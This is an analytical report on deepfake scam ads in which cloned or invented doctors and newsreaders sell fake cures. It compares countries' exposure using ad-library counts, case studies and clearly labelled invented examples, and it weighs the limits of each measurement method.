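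An invented example shows how both mistakes cost money. Each person receives three offers, each putting €100 at risk. If the other party is honest, the offers make a profit of €20, €100 and €300 respectively. If not, the person loses the €100. Sixty per cent of people are honest, but nobody knows this, so each person accepts the offers that look profitable given their own beliefs about how many people are honest.

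| Share of people believed honest | Offers accepted | Average profit | Average number of times cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | All three | €132 | 1.2 |
| 60% (correct) | The €100 and €300 offers | €160 | 0.8 |
| 30% | The €300 offer only | €140 | 0.4 |

The most trusting person takes the €20 offer, which loses €28 on average. The least trusting person turns down the €100 offer, which would have made €20. The person with accurate beliefs earns the most but still gets cheated twice as often as the least trusting person.

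Butler and colleagues suggest that people form wrong beliefs about others because they judge others by themselves. They tested this with a trust game, in which one player can send money to another, the experimenter multiplies it, and the second player decides how much to give back. More trustworthy players expected more from others. Players with moderate expectations earned the most.

Butler and colleagues also found that people who trusted more reported more cheating by banks, plumbers and mechanics, and when buying food or second-hand goods. Reverse causation is unlikely to explain this, because being cheated should make people less trusting. If being cheated does reduce trust, the real effect of trust is larger than it appears in the survey.

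But the trusting person in the table gets cheated most only because they accept the most offers. Every offer is equally likely to be crooked, so the result does not show that trusting people are worse at spotting a crook. For scam ads, the question is whether trusting people buy more from all ads or are particularly bad at spotting fake ones. Better warnings would help more in the second case.

The finding is also hard to reconcile with the American survey by Dearden and colleagues, in which general trust did not predict who would invest with a friend of friends promising a 300 per cent return. Dearden's survey posed one hypothetical choice, while Butler and colleagues asked about real dealings. However, Dearden's fictional investment promoter is closer to what a scam ad offers than a plumber is, because the customer meets the plumber.

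In Butler and colleagues' account, the right amount of trust depends on how trustworthy the surrounding population is, so the fact that 83 per cent of Swedes trust most people does not show that they trust too much. If most Swedes are honest, that trust is well informed. But accurate beliefs about their neighbours are little help in judging who is behind an ad from a foreign scammer.

### What should happen in low-trust countries

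Low generalized trust could protect people from impersonation scams, because someone who suspects strangers will also suspect their ads. It could also make a familiar face more valuable to scammers, because nothing else will persuade such a person to buy. Both predictions can be true.

Suppose a scammer shows the same ad to 10,000 people in each of two countries. In the high-trust country, four people buy when an unknown actor presents the cream and six buy when a local newsreader does. In the low-trust country, one person buys from the actor and four buy from the newsreader. Both versions sell less in the low-trust country, which matches the first prediction. But the newsreader adds three sales there and only two in the high-trust country, which matches the second.

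A scammer deciding where to advertise would choose the high-trust country because total sales would be higher there. A scammer deciding whether to make a local version would consider how many extra sales it would bring. That number mattered more when a convincing local version required a local actor. Software can now produce one cheaply, so scammers can use a local face wherever it adds any sales. The two predictions conflict only if low trust also reduces the newsreader's advantage, for instance because viewers suspect her of taking bribes.

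Neither prediction has much to do with language size. Sweden and Turkey are at opposite ends of Pew's ranking, and Turkish has several times as many speakers as Swedish. Trinidad and Tobago, which has a small population but speaks English, is near the bottom of the radius-adjusted ranking. If smaller language markets do suffer more from these scams, a general difference in trust is unlikely to be the reason.

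Doctors rank at or near the top for trust almost everywhere, so impersonating them should work well in large and small markets alike. A high share of fake doctors among a small country's scam ads is therefore not evidence that scammers have targeted that country specifically. The use of newsreaders should vary more between countries. Scammers should impersonate them often where one broadcaster is both popular and trusted, as in Singapore. In the Philippines, newsreaders should appear less often relative to doctors if the collapse of trust in news there extends to individual presenters.

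### Why national averages are not enough

Comparing countries' trust scores with the share of their people who fall for scams could mislead even if the figures were perfect. Inferring how individuals behave from the averages of their groups is a mistake called the ecological fallacy. In the invented countries below, the more trusting country has more victims, yet within each country the trusting people are less likely to be victims.

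| Invented country | Share who trust strangers | Victims among the trusting | Victims among the wary | Victims overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 80% | 4% | 8% | 4.8% |
| South | 20% | 1.5% | 3% | 2.7% |

Wary people are twice as likely as trusting people to become victims in both countries, but the shares of trusting people and the overall victim rates alone would suggest that trust makes people vulnerable. North has more victims because scammers aim more ads at it, perhaps because its people have more money to spend. Real data could easily contain this pattern, since Pew found that trust tends to be higher in high-income countries than in middle-income ones. A fair comparison would at least have to account for how many scam ads people in each country see. The same caution applies to the apparent link between trusting populations and Ponzi schemes in American states.

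National figures for trust in doctors may mislead in the same way. In a country where 70 per cent of people trust doctors, the minority who don't might be the main customers for fake cures. The Slovenian ad could have appealed to both groups. It used a surgeon's authority, but it also featured a quarrel with the pharmacists, which suits viewers who already distrust the medical profession.

### Counting the victims

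National victim figures are also hard to compare, because the share of victims who report fraud differs between countries. Suppose 1,000 people per million fall for a scam in one country and 30 per cent of them report it to the police, while in another country 2,000 per million fall for it and 10 per cent report it. Police would record 300 cases per million in the first country and 200 in the second, so the country with half as many victims would appear to have the bigger problem.

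Fraud reporting probably depends on trust too. In Indonesia and South Africa, Ipsos found the police among the least trusted professions, and victims who don't expect the police to help have little reason to report fraud. If people in low-trust countries report less, recorded fraud will be higher in high-trust countries even where the true rates are equal. A researcher could then mistake the effect of trust on reporting for an effect on fraud itself.

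Surveys that ask a random sample about their losses don't rely on police reports, but they still depend on people realising they were cheated. A man whose arthritis cream did nothing may decide that it doesn't work for everyone. The more he trusted the surgeon in the ad, the more likely he is to think so, and the less likely he is to mention it to an interviewer. The surveys would then miss the victims that the trust hypothesis predicts.

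Butler and colleagues' data on cheating come closest to testing these predictions, but they concern plumbers and used goods, and they compare individuals rather than markets. Researchers could test the predictions by showing people in several countries a set of real scam ads and asking, without using the word "fraud", which ads they had seen, whether they recognised the person, and whether they had bought the product. The survey would also need to measure how much each respondent trusts strangers, doctors and the presenter shown. Researchers could then compare trusting and wary people who live in the same country and saw the same ad.

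## How scammers choose and adapt local faces

Surveys show that people trust doctors more than almost anyone else. Scammers in Taiwan have chosen to impersonate doctors at the top of the profession: Wei-Ming Chen, who runs Taipei Veterans General Hospital; Da-Wen Lu, a glaucoma specialist at Tri-Service General Hospital; Shan-Chwen Chang, a vice president of National Taiwan University; and Jin-Shing Chen, who heads surgery at that university's hospital. The journalist Chen described their cases for the Taiwan FactCheck Center.

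### Taiwan's senior doctors

In 2022, sellers used Lu's name to market eye drops that supposedly cured almost every eye disease. In March 2026, scammers made several AI versions of him, which promoted supplements for the heart and blood vessels as well as for dry eyes. Many patients brought the products to his clinic to ask whether they should take them.

The labels on many of these products named factories in Chinese provinces such as Guizhou and Guangdong. Lu says the same product often appears on many shopping sites, each with a different fake video, and concludes that a large organisation is behind them. But several unrelated sellers buying from the same factories would produce the same pattern, and the domain records don't show which explanation is right. Of the three shops Chen checked, two had registration addresses in Shanxi and Fujian and the third in Arizona, and all three used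 privacy services that hide the owner. People who buy a domain supply their own address, so the records are weak evidence of where the owners were.

Jin-Shing Chen estimates that more than a dozen campaigns have used his name. In one video, presented by a synthetic news anchor, his clone recommends herbal lozenges that supposedly reverse pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs, and offers NT$100,000 (roughly US$3,000) of his own money to make them affordable. So many patients booked appointments to ask where they could buy such products that he put up a notice outside his clinic saying he does not sell medicine.

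Scammers sometimes seem to value a senior title more than the right specialty. Wei-Ming Chen, an orthopaedic surgeon, is a plausible face for a pain cream, but clones of him have also been used to sell nasal sprays and kidney supplements. Scammers also made Erik Brecelj, the Slovenian cancer surgeon, appear to sell an arthritis cream.

These patients did ask the doctor who had supposedly endorsed the medicine, but some had already spent considerable sums before they got an appointment. They can now check more quickly by calling the hospital's main phone line, where staff tell callers that its doctors do not sell medicine online.

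### A newsreader introduces a doctor

In May 2026, a Facebook ad in New Zealand appeared to show Mike McRoberts, one of the country's best-known television journalists, interviewing Divya Perumal, an Auckland ophthalmologist. According to mivision's *Deepfake Scam Hits NZ Ophthalmologist* (2026), the ad presented her as the creator of the treatment it was selling. SmarterArticles' *Your Doctor Is Being Cloned* (2026) reports that the ad promised to reverse glaucoma, cataracts and dementia, and that the fake Perumal called the medical industry a cartel. NBR, the business news outlet where McRoberts works, treats both of them as victims in its report *Deepfake eye scam a public safety risk*.

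Most New Zealanders had probably never heard of Perumal, but in this format a familiar journalist appears to have invited her and checked who she is. This lets the scammer use a doctor with no public following.

Scammers have also paired a doctor with a television presenter in other countries. InSight+, an Australian medical news site, describes a fake interview between the diabetes specialist Jonathan Shaw and the television host Karl Stefanovic. AI Incident Database's *Report 5321* (2025) records one between the New Zealand doctor Rinki Murphy and the journalist Jack Tame. In the Slovenian video, the presenter was Erika Žnidaršič. This pattern could help platforms, because a platform that enrolled a presenter in face matching could check every ad showing that presenter, even if the doctor was little known.

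The New Zealand case also shows a defence outside the platform. Perumal could not get Meta to remove the ad, but banks blocked some patients' payments for the product as fraudulent, according to Eye on Optics' *Auckland ophthalmologist victim of deepfake video*. The seller then urged those patients to send their card details, saying it had reserved the item for them for a limited time.

In Denmark, scammers used a familiar television setting. B.T.'s *Falske reklamer med Søren Brostrøm har ført til fejlmedicinering* (2026) describes a fake in which Søren Brostrøm, who became nationally known as head of the Danish Health Authority during the pandemic, praises a medicine from the sofa of the morning show *Go' Morgen Danmark*. Two men in their 80s bought the medicine because they believed he had recommended it, and ended up taking the wrong medication. One man's doctor said it was "impossible"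 to explain to him what a deepfake was.

### One language, different faces

UZ Gent, a university hospital in Dutch-speaking Belgium, warned the public in August 2026 about videos in which its staff seemed to recommend supplements and medicines. Professor Piet Hoebeke, one of those impersonated, went to the police. Newsmonkey's *UZ Gent waarschuwt voor AI-deepfakes* (2026) calls it Belgium's third major such incident in six months. The earlier ones involved Marc Van Ranst and Geert Meyfroidt of UZ Leuven, and the fake video of Meyfroidt advertised a homeopathic slimming product.

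Scammers can also use a hospital's name and logo. UZ Leuven's *Fake advertising on social media* (2025) warns of ads that used both, and says the hospital has no link to the person shown. Face matching would not help if that person were invented, but a platform could look for the logo.

In *Increase in deepfakes also affects healthcare providers*, the Dutch hospital Radboudumc asks the public to send it suspected fakes of its staff through a form. Hospitals that collect such reports would be a good place for an investigator to start. Their reports are also local, which matters because a professor from Ghent is unlikely to mean much to people in Nijmegen, even though people in both cities speak Dutch.

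Scammers also use different faces for different French-speaking audiences. In France, they used Michel Cymes, a television doctor. The Guardian Nigeria reported that he told AFP he was taking legal action against Meta. In Montreal, they used François Marquis, who heads intensive care at Maisonneuve-Rosemont Hospital. People phoned him to ask whether he had really discovered something and whether they could get it. A doctor quoted in CBC's *Quebec physicians warn of deepfake scams using their likeness to sell medications* said the main problem was that "people do buy the stuff". Pelley (2026), in *Deepfake doctors peddling bogus cures are becoming more convincing*, found that Canadian doctors still had no clear way to get the videos taken down.

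Localized trust can therefore cover a much smaller area than a language does. A comparison of "French" with "Dutch" would combine Quebec with France and Belgium with the Netherlands, and might miss a gap within either pair. English has the same divisions, as the cases from Australia and New Zealand show.

### What a scammer can reuse

In December 2024, the fake Jonathan Shaw said that metformin, a standard diabetes drug, was not enough and that doctors who still prescribed it were "idiots". Within weeks, a clone of Sir Jim Mann, a New Zealand diabetes specialist, announced a new natural medicine and said patients should no longer use the standard drug, Mann told RNZ (2025). The two scripts may have different authors, since scammers copy each other, but neither needed much adapting to its country beyond the choice of doctor.

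Scammers can reuse either the face or the product. Murphy told Health New Zealand that she had seen many versions of herself promoting different products for diabetes or weight loss (*Health NZ warns against diabetes scams on social media*). Driver found an international network of pages that promotes the same joint-pain treatment but changes the "local surgeon" credited with it (*Fake surgeons target those in pain with Facebook ads*).

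An invented example shows why cheap local versions of an ad matter most in small markets. Suppose a scammer has already paid for a script, a product and a web shop, and earns €30 on each sale after paying for the goods and the ads. Filming a local version with a hired actor costs €1,500, so the scammer needs 50 sales to break even. Making one with software costs €60, which two sales cover. In a country where only 30 people would buy, the filmed version loses €600 and the synthetic one makes €840.

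By this arithmetic, small markets are now worth targeting, though they once were not. That would increase the number of scams aimed at them even if platforms protected every market equally well.

Some costs still depend on the language. The network in the Eurojust case used call-centre operators who posed as doctors. A scammer who sells that way in Slovenia needs people or software that can hold a conversation in Slovene, while a web shop that takes card payments needs only a translated page. If these costs matter, scammers should rely relatively more on web shops and less on sales calls in the smallest language markets.

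Scammers can easily find a face to use. Health New Zealand says that they particularly target doctors who also do research. EBU Spotlight's *‘Deepfake epidemic’* reports that the fake of Karan Rajan, a British surgeon with millions of followers, used a podcast interview from early 2023. But scammers don't need a doctor with a following. David Taylor-Robinson, the Liverpool professor in the menopause video, was not on TikTok.

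Jo McClintock, president of New Zealand's diabetes society, said in a May 2025 statement carried by Scoop that deepfakes had mostly targeted celebrities until recently. Cheaper software or attempts to evade face matching could explain the move to local doctors.

### Doctors who do not exist

*Classifying Physician Deepfakes* (Athni, 2026), published in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, sorts these fakes into types. For someone testing defences, the most important distinction is whether the doctor exists. An ad with an invented doctor is not synthetic impersonation fraud in the strict sense, because it copies no real person, but it can sell the same cream with the same script.

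Videos appeared to show doctors from Guy's and St Thomas', a London hospital trust, endorsing weight-loss patches, but the trust checked the names and found that none belonged to its staff (deputy chief medical officer, quoted in Pye (2026), *Hospital warns of AI-generated videos falsely showing doctors endorsing weight loss products*). Summers, in *Fake AI doctors used to promote one-star antifungal treatment*, found invented medical experts in dozens of Facebook ads for a single antifungal pen. WeLiveSecurity, the news site of the security company ESET, traced a "gynaecologist" with 13 years of experience to a video-making app's avatar library.

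| Who appears in the ad | Can a platform enrol the face? | Who has a reason to complain? |
|---|---|---|
| A clone of a real doctor | Yes, in advance | The doctor and the hospital |
| An invented doctor at a real hospital | Only after the face has appeared in an ad | The hospital |
| A stock avatar playing a doctor | Yes, but honest advertisers use the same avatar | The company that supplies the avatar |
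| An invented doctor with a newly generated face and no employer | Only after the face has appeared in an ad | Buyers, if they realise they were cheated |

A scammer who invents a doctor avoids most of the complaints but loses the credibility that a real doctor's name gives an ad. A viewer who looks up Divya Perumal, for example, will find a real ophthalmologist. RNZ's *Fake New Zealand doctors are trying to sell you GLP-1 weight loss* (2025) established that "Dr Anna Kowalska", who offered "trusted expertise" on weight-loss products supposedly made in New Zealand, does not exist, so a search should turn up no such doctor. Kowalska is a common Polish surname, so somebody may have reused a Polish campaign without changing the name, although New Zealand could easily have a real doctor called Kowalska.

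The evidence of reuse across languages is better for Taiwan. In June 2026, the Taiwan FactCheck Center and the National Institute of Cyber Security examined 74 YouTube channels that regularly published videos of AI-generated doctors. The thumbnails almost always showed a white coat and a headline such as "Everyone over 60 must watch this." Nearly two-thirds of the channels had names built from the same small set of words, including "health" and "retirement". Some videos in the wider genre credited real hospitals with invented discoveries, such as a probiotic that cures diabetes.

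Several channels had Chinese names but Vietnamese, Polish or Portuguese words in their handles, the identifiers in a channel's web address. The researchers think someone created the channels in bulk for other audiences and later renamed them, since a handle can be harder to change than a display name. The operators might instead have bought used accounts. In either case, a channel whose current videos are all in Chinese may have a history in another language, which a reviewer who looks only at the videos would miss.

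Fifteen of the 74 channels dropped health overnight and switched to subjects such as welfare payments, financial crises and wars. That suggests their owners mainly wanted viewers and used doctors to attract them. Science Feedback's *Beware of AI-generated doctors giving health advice on social media* (2026) reports the same suspicion about several English-language TikTok accounts. Science Feedback found 18 accounts within a few hours, some of which used clones of real doctors, including the hosts of the podcast *Talking With Docs*. Most had several hundred thousand followers. TikTok's programme for paying creators requires 10,000 followers and 100,000 views in 30 days, so an account can earn money without selling supplements. Its owner can also sell it to a scammer later.

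*Advarer om falske læger på YouTube* (Hartung, 2026) describes white-coated doctors on YouTube in Denmark who do not exist. Such videos are also thriving in English, so finding them in Danish or Chinese doesn't show that those audiences are worse protected than English speakers.

In Kenya, a scammer built a pitch around a health problem that viewers had. allAfrica's *The Algorithm Will See You Now* (2026), an analysis by Ummie Muturi, describes a TikTok video in which an AI-generated doctor recommends herbal supplements for polycystic ovary syndrome, a common hormonal condition. The doctor wore a checked shirt and sat beside panellists who never moved. Viewers described their symptoms in the comments, and the account's owner sent them to a payment page. Muturi posted a comment warning them that the doctor was synthetic, but it disappeared.

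Muturi argues that fake doctors succeed in Kenya because care is expensive and medical negligence has made people distrust the profession. The fake doctors claim that the medical establishment hides simple, affordable cures. If Muturi is right, low trust in doctors offers little protection against a fake one. But this is one person's explanation of why the videos work, and testing it would require sales data or an experiment.

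### Does it help to know the person?

Familiarity might help viewers notice a wrong voice, or it might make them listen less critically. The cases contain anecdotes that point both ways.

Mann told the NZ Herald that his clone had fooled intelligent people, "including people that I know well". Sanjay Gupta, a doctor who reports for CNN, said that fakes of him had deceived some of his acquaintances, according to Axios' *Doctors' growing AI deepfakes problem* (2026). The American Medical Association's chief executive described a doctor whose own mother believed a fabricated video of her daughter, a case repeated in The Next Web's *AI-generated ‘doctors’ peddling fake cures on TikTok are a ‘huge danger’*.

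Catherine McGrath, who runs the bank Westpac in New Zealand, had the opposite experience. She told The Spinoff that some people who knew her well saw an ad with her AI-made image and took it for an April Fool's joke. The ad appeared on 1 April, which must have helped, and it used an image, so they had no voice to judge. They may simply have known that she would not promote such an investment. Rajan also predicts that people who don't follow him will be more easily fooled.

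These stories can't show which effect is stronger, because a mother who believes a fake of her daughter makes a more memorable story than one who spots it and scrolls on. SmarterArticles cites a review of 56 papers in which people identified synthetic media correctly 55.54 per cent of the time, but an overall accuracy figure can hide the effect of familiarity. These invented results show how, with each group watching 100 fakes and 100 genuine clips of the same newsreader.

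| Viewers | Fakes spotted | Genuine clips called fake | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers to her | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| Regular viewers, if they notice the wrong voice | 75 | 15 | 80% |
| Regular viewers, if they mostly just trust her | 30 | 10 | 60% |

In the last row, regular viewers are exactly as accurate as strangers, because fakes deceive them 70 times instead of 50 but they also believe more of the genuine clips. An experiment therefore has to report both how often people believe fakes and how often they reject genuine clips. It should also test voice and picture separately, and include clips in which the newsreader says something out of character, because people who know her may judge the message rather than the sound.

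If familiarity does help people spot fakes, the best face for a scammer would be one that many people recognise but few know well. Mann fits that description, as he said many people are "aware of my name, even if they don't know me". A head of surgery would be safer to impersonate than a nightly newsreader, although there are far more recordings of a newsreader from which to build a good clone.

### How the cases came to light

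Most of these cases are public because somebody recognised the person and told them, a hospital issued a warning, or a fact-checker went looking. A colleague alerted Taylor-Robinson, and another sent the South African urologist Kgomotso Mathabe a link to the ad that used her face, according to Medical Brief. An invented doctor has no colleagues to recognise the face, so the published record may overstate how often scammers clone real doctors. Suppose scammers run 100 campaigns with cloned doctors and 100 with invented ones, and the press reports 50 of the first group and five of the second. Clones would appear to be ten times as common.

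Countries are hard to compare for the same reason. Taiwan has a fact-checking centre that investigates medical scams, and the country's most senior doctors were willing to talk. A country with no reported cases may have no scams, or it may have nobody looking for them. The cases also don't show what share of local faces the platforms blocked.

*할머니, 건강 유튜브 봐요?* (김, 2026) reports a South Korean count that did not depend on complaints. A member of parliament obtained the data from a public health agency. They cover the 100 most-viewed YouTube videos about older people's health posted in April 2026. Forty-two used AI, and in 24 of those the speaker posed as a doctor or other expert. Only six of the 100 videos featured a real expert. The count excludes paid ads and videos that few people watched. Anyone could repeat it in English, Danish and Chinese with the same search terms and the same rules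 for what counts as an expert.

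## Measuring exposure market by market

Public ad libraries let investigators count paid scam ads without relying on complaints. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large platforms to assess and reduce risks such as scam advertising. It also requires Meta to publish the ads it shows in the EU and keep each one available for a year after it last ran. Anyone can search these ads by keyword and see how many accounts each one reached.

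### Searching for scams in an ad library

The library has no category for scams, so investigators have to choose search terms, which determine the ads they find. Reset Tech began in 2024 with a list of about 20 health products and added others. To qualify, a product generally had to be advertised on both Facebook and Google, share an advertiser with a product already on the list, and appear on one of several linked shopping or fake review sites. By 2026 the list had 390 products. Health authorities or consumer organisations had flagged 76 of them as illegal, unsafe or harmful.

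The researchers first searched for ads by slogan, because advertisers translated the same few sentences into many languages. When the wording began to vary more, they searched by product name, which Meta's search can detect on packaging in pictures. They also went through the other ads from every page they found, and dropped those for unrelated scams such as fake investments. This produced the collection of 350,549 Facebook ads, launched between 2020 and 2026, with a cumulative EU reach of 878 million.

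Reset Tech found only 2,073 Google ads for the same products, with between 5.9 and 8.3 million views in the EU. But users can search Google's ad library only by advertiser name or web domain, not by slogan. Using test profiles, the researchers saw YouTube ads for these products that they then could not find in the library. The low count for Google may therefore reflect the search tool more than the number of scams.

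### Exposures per resident

Dividing a country's total reach by its population gives the average number of exposures per resident, where one exposure is one account seeing one ad. For Hungary, 110 million divided by 9.54 million is about 11.5 exposures per resident.

The table does this for the ten countries where Reset Tech found the most ads, using Eurostat population figures. The January 2026 figures for the five largest countries come from Euronews' *Where is the EU's population growing the most* (2026), and Portugal's, also for January 2026, comes from ECO News' *Portugal becomes EU's ninth most populous country*. The other four are 2025 figures from Eunomist's *Population Across EU Member States*.

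| Country | Ads | Reach (millions) | Population (millions) | Exposures per resident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary | 43,846 | 110 | 9.5 | 11.5 |
| Bulgaria | 13,774 | 59 | 6.4 | 9.2 |
| Portugal | 22,629 | 76 | 11.4 | 6.7 |
| Romania | 27,070 | 110 | 19.0 | 5.8 |
| Poland | 23,093 | 87 | 36.3 | 2.4 |
| Italy | 79,252 | 132 | 58.9 | 2.2 |
| Austria | 14,522 | 18 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| Spain | 32,960 | 88 | 49.6 | 1.8 |
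| France | 21,388 | 35 | 69.1 | 0.5 |
| Germany | 24,289 | 37 | 83.5 | 0.4 |

Hungarians had about 26 times as many exposures per head as Germans. Hungary had 1.8 times as many ads, each ad reached about 1.6 times as many accounts, and Germany's population was almost nine times as large. The exposure counts are totals over several years, mostly from 2023 onwards. The per-head figures are averages, so it's possible that a minority of Hungarians saw dozens of these ads and most saw none.

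The ten countries account for 752 million of the 878 million exposures. If their figures don't overlap, that leaves 126 million for the other 17 EU countries, which have about 100 million people, or roughly 1.3 exposures per person. This group includes Slovenia, Denmark and the Baltic states, so heavy exposure is not widespread among Europe's smaller languages. A single country in the group could still have a very high rate, because Reset Tech ranked countries by number of ads. Slovenia has only about 2 million people, so a reach of 20 million from a few thousand ads would bring its exposure per person close to Hungary's without putting it on the list.

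The Irish Times' *Facebook, Google 'profited from adverts for illegal medicines', report claims* (2026) notes that the report has no figures for Ireland either. An Irish figure would have been useful because Ireland is a small country whose main language is English. A high figure there would suggest that something about small countries attracts these ads, regardless of language.

### Austria and Germany

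Language alone does not explain the differences in exposure between countries. Austrians had 4.4 times as many exposures per head as Germans, even though a detector or reviewer that works in German can serve both countries. Portuguese has more speakers than German, most of them in Brazil, yet Portugal's rate was 15 times Germany's.

Hungary's rate was about six times Austria's. If a fourfold gap can arise between two countries that share a language, this sixfold gap is weak evidence that language is responsible.

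One campaign might be enough to create a gap like Austria's. *A Pill Hard To Swallow* (Bouchaud, Romano et al., 2025), a separate study of Meta's library, found a single slimming script whose ads had a total reach of 48.8 million. Austria's total for all 390 products was 18 million, so its position in the table could depend on where a few advertisers spent their money.

More active authorities are a less likely explanation. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) lists the orders to act against illegal content that each country sent the company in the first half of 2025. Bulgaria sent 116, twice as many per head as Germany, yet its exposure was about 20 times higher. Germany sent 744 and Austria none, which does fit the idea that German authorities keep scams away. Only a fifth of the 1,965 orders from all EU countries concerned fraud.

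The gap may also be smaller than it appears. Many of the ads targeted several countries at once, and Reset Tech does not specify how it divided their reach. Meta's library breaks down an EU ad's reach by country, so the 18 million may include only Austrian accounts. But if it is the full reach of every ad that targeted Austria, it includes Germans too. In that case, if all of those ads ran in both countries and reached people in proportion to population, only 1.8 million of the exposures would be Austrian, or 0.2 per resident, which is lower than the German rate. A repeat count could avoid this ambiguity by adding up the reach in each country separately.

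### Could errors explain the Hungarian figure?

Only some of these ads impersonate anyone. Reset Tech found 350 public figures named in the text of the ads, at least 230 of them doctors. Many other ads show a face without a name, and Reset Tech gives no total for ads that impersonate someone. The share could easily differ between countries. Hungarians had 26 times as many exposures per head as Germans overall, so even if every German ad impersonated a real person, Hungarians would still have more exposures to impersonation per head unless the share in Hungary was below about 4 per cent. Many of the older ads must have used ordinary photographs and editing rather than AI, because Reset Tech saw these campaigns shift towards AI-generated material only from 2025.

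Dividing by population also ignores how many people use Facebook. If, hypothetically, 70 per cent of Hungarians and 35 per cent of Germans used it, the gap per user would be 13-fold. Age matters as well, since about 300,000 of the ads included people over 35 in their target audience. The best denominator would be the number of Facebook accounts in the age group the ads targeted.

The product list is a more serious concern. Reset Tech added products that shared an advertiser with one already listed, so if the list happened to include a busy Hungarian advertiser early on, Reset Tech would add the rest of that advertiser's range, while it might never find a seller active only in France. Some of the shopping sites carried 600 to 800 products, most of which Reset Tech could not verify and left out. However, it also found new products through a German consumer organisation's warning, which should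 have favoured Germany.

Bouchaud and colleagues at AI Forensics, a nonprofit that investigates platforms, searched for suspect ads without a product list. They had collected more than 450 million ads from Meta's library since August 2023. They looked for texts that at least five different pages had published, since an honest business rarely needs dozens of unrelated pages to run the same ad. They translated the resulting 226,000 texts into English and searched them for medical terms. They found more than 46,000 ads for dubious treatments, with a total reach of 292 million.

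Their results suggest that Reset Tech's method misses many ads in France. The slimming script, in which a celebrity "destroys the weight loss industry", ran in France, Germany and Spain with different celebrities in each country. Searches for three of the French entertainers, Marilou Berry, Artus and Laurence Boccolini, found another 1,688 ads with a reach of 24.5 million. That reach is equal to 70 per cent of Reset Tech's total for France, even though the searches covered only three names and a shorter period. Some of the viewers may have been in Belgium.

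This method is biased in the opposite direction. A scammer who needs 50 pages to cover France may need only three in Slovenia, and the Slovenian text would then fall below the five-page threshold. A poor translation from a less common language could also hide the medical term. If both methods produced the same ranking of countries, a researcher could be more confident in it.

Neither method handles video well, because both rely mainly on text or on words that Meta's search can read in a picture. Reset Tech says it could not retrieve video ads through keyword searches. Deepfakes of newsreaders and doctors are usually videos, so the count is least reliable for the ads that matter most here. Searching for the impersonated person's name would find some of them, but only those with the name in their text.

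Ads also disappear from the library. Of the 206,405 ads in the collection that advertisers launched from March 2025 onwards, 45 per cent were no longer available by March 2026, despite the DSA's one-year rule, so an investigator who started looking that month would have missed them. If Meta deletes German scams sooner than Hungarian ones, Germany's total falls partly because fewer people see each ad, which is real protection, and partly because fewer ads stay in the library long enough to be counted, which is a measurement error. Saving every new ad daily, in all countries, would remove most of that error.

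For Germany to match Hungary's rate, the true German total would have to be about 960 million instead of 37 million. Missing products, videos and deleted ads could each raise the German figure, but they would raise the Hungarian one too. Hungarians therefore probably saw more of these ads per head than Germans did, though the factor of 26 is unreliable. The differences in the middle of the table, such as Poland's 2.4 against Spain's 1.8, are too small to mean much.

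### What English and Spanish speakers see

Americans also see many synthetic impersonation scams. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that studies online platforms, examined ads for fake benefits from Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people. According to the Alliance for Retired Americans' *Social Media Platform Meta Made Millions from Fraudulent Medicare Ads on Facebook* (2026), ads from 30 of the most active scam accounts were viewed an estimated 215 million times in a year. People aged 65 and over accounted for nearly three-quarters of those views.

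With about 60 million Americans in that age group, this comes to between two and three views each, or about 0.6 per person across the whole population. These figures are not directly comparable with the European ones, which measure reach, because someone who sees the same ad five times adds five views but only one to the reach. But the American views come from 30 accounts in one year, while the German figure of 0.4 comes from 22,320 pages over several years.

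All About Cookies' *Meta Made $14.3 Million From Facebook Medicare Scam Ads That Hit Seniors* reports that many ads used deepfakes of people such as Donald Trump, Joe Biden, Oprah Winfrey and Brad Pitt. Neither a reviewer's failure to recognise a regional celebrity nor a shortage of English training data explains why these ads got through.

Other investigations found similar scams in the US. Campaign for Accountability's *TTP Report* (2025) summarises a Tech Transparency Project study that identified 63 scam advertisers. They had spent $49 million on more than 150,000 ads, often for fictitious government benefits. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Grandma got her gun* (2026) describes ads that used AI-generated material to promote fake concealed-carry gun permits and reached millions of people.

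The American studies concentrate on government benefits and politics partly because of what Meta keeps. Its ad library archives ads about politics and social issues. *The Hidden Game*, by Canadian researchers at the Social Media Lab, explains that the library does not archive ordinary marketing ads, even deceptive ones, and when Meta removes a scammer's page, those ads often disappear too. Outside the EU, an ad in which a fake surgeon sells arthritis cream may therefore leave no lasting public record. Nobody can build an American equivalent of the European table from the archive, so a shortage of American examples of such ads would not show that Americans see few of them.

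The American data, unlike the European data, include ad costs. One fake Trump ad for a grocery card reached between 200,000 and 250,000 people in about 21 hours at an estimated cost of $10,000 to $15,000, or between 4 and 7.5 cents a person. If reaching a Hungarian costs a tenth as much, the same budget buys ten times as many exposures there, which could explain much of Hungary's high rate even if Meta's defences do not differ between markets. Reset Tech could not test this, because Meta does not disclose what advertisers spend on commercial ads in the EU.

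Paid ads are only part of the exposure. In August 2026 the Spanish fact-checkers at Maldita.es collected 232 Facebook accounts and pages that publish AI-generated health advice in English and Spanish. According to their report, *From Doctors to Healers*, these accounts had more than 81.5 million followers, and 36.2 per cent of the accounts showed AI-generated doctors. Many sold supplements, guides or books, and the same sales links often appeared on accounts in different languages.

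However, the 148 accounts that posed as grandparents, Amish people, healers and similar characters had 70.7 million of the followers, leaving about 10.8 million for the doctors and health pages. Most of these characters were invented, so few of the 148 accounts would count as synthetic impersonation fraud.

Follower counts are a poor measure of exposure, since many followers never see a given post and people who don't follow an account may see it anyway. Maldita.es found the accounts in English and Spanish by looking in users' feeds and searching among the followers of accounts it had already found. Its figures show that AI health advice has a very large audience in both languages. They can't show whether the audience is proportionally larger or smaller in Hungarian, because nobody ran the same search in Hungarian.

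### Comparing removal rates

High exposure in Hungary could mean that scammers submit more ads there or that Meta stops a smaller share of them. Meta's removal counts do not distinguish between the two. In the first half of 2025, Meta removed nearly 2.5 million pieces of advertising and commerce content in the EU under its rules on medical and healthcare products, but its DSA report does not break these down by country or language.

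Platforms publish country-level figures on disinfocode.eu under the EU's code on disinformation. In the second half of 2025, Meta removed over 30,000 ads in Hungary under its rules on health misinformation, inauthentic behaviour and election interference, compared with over 23,000 in Germany. That is about 11 times as many per head in Hungary, but Meta may have had more to remove there. The reported German total for all removed ads is also lower than the total for those three rules alone, at just over 21,000, so either one figure is wrong or the columns count different things.

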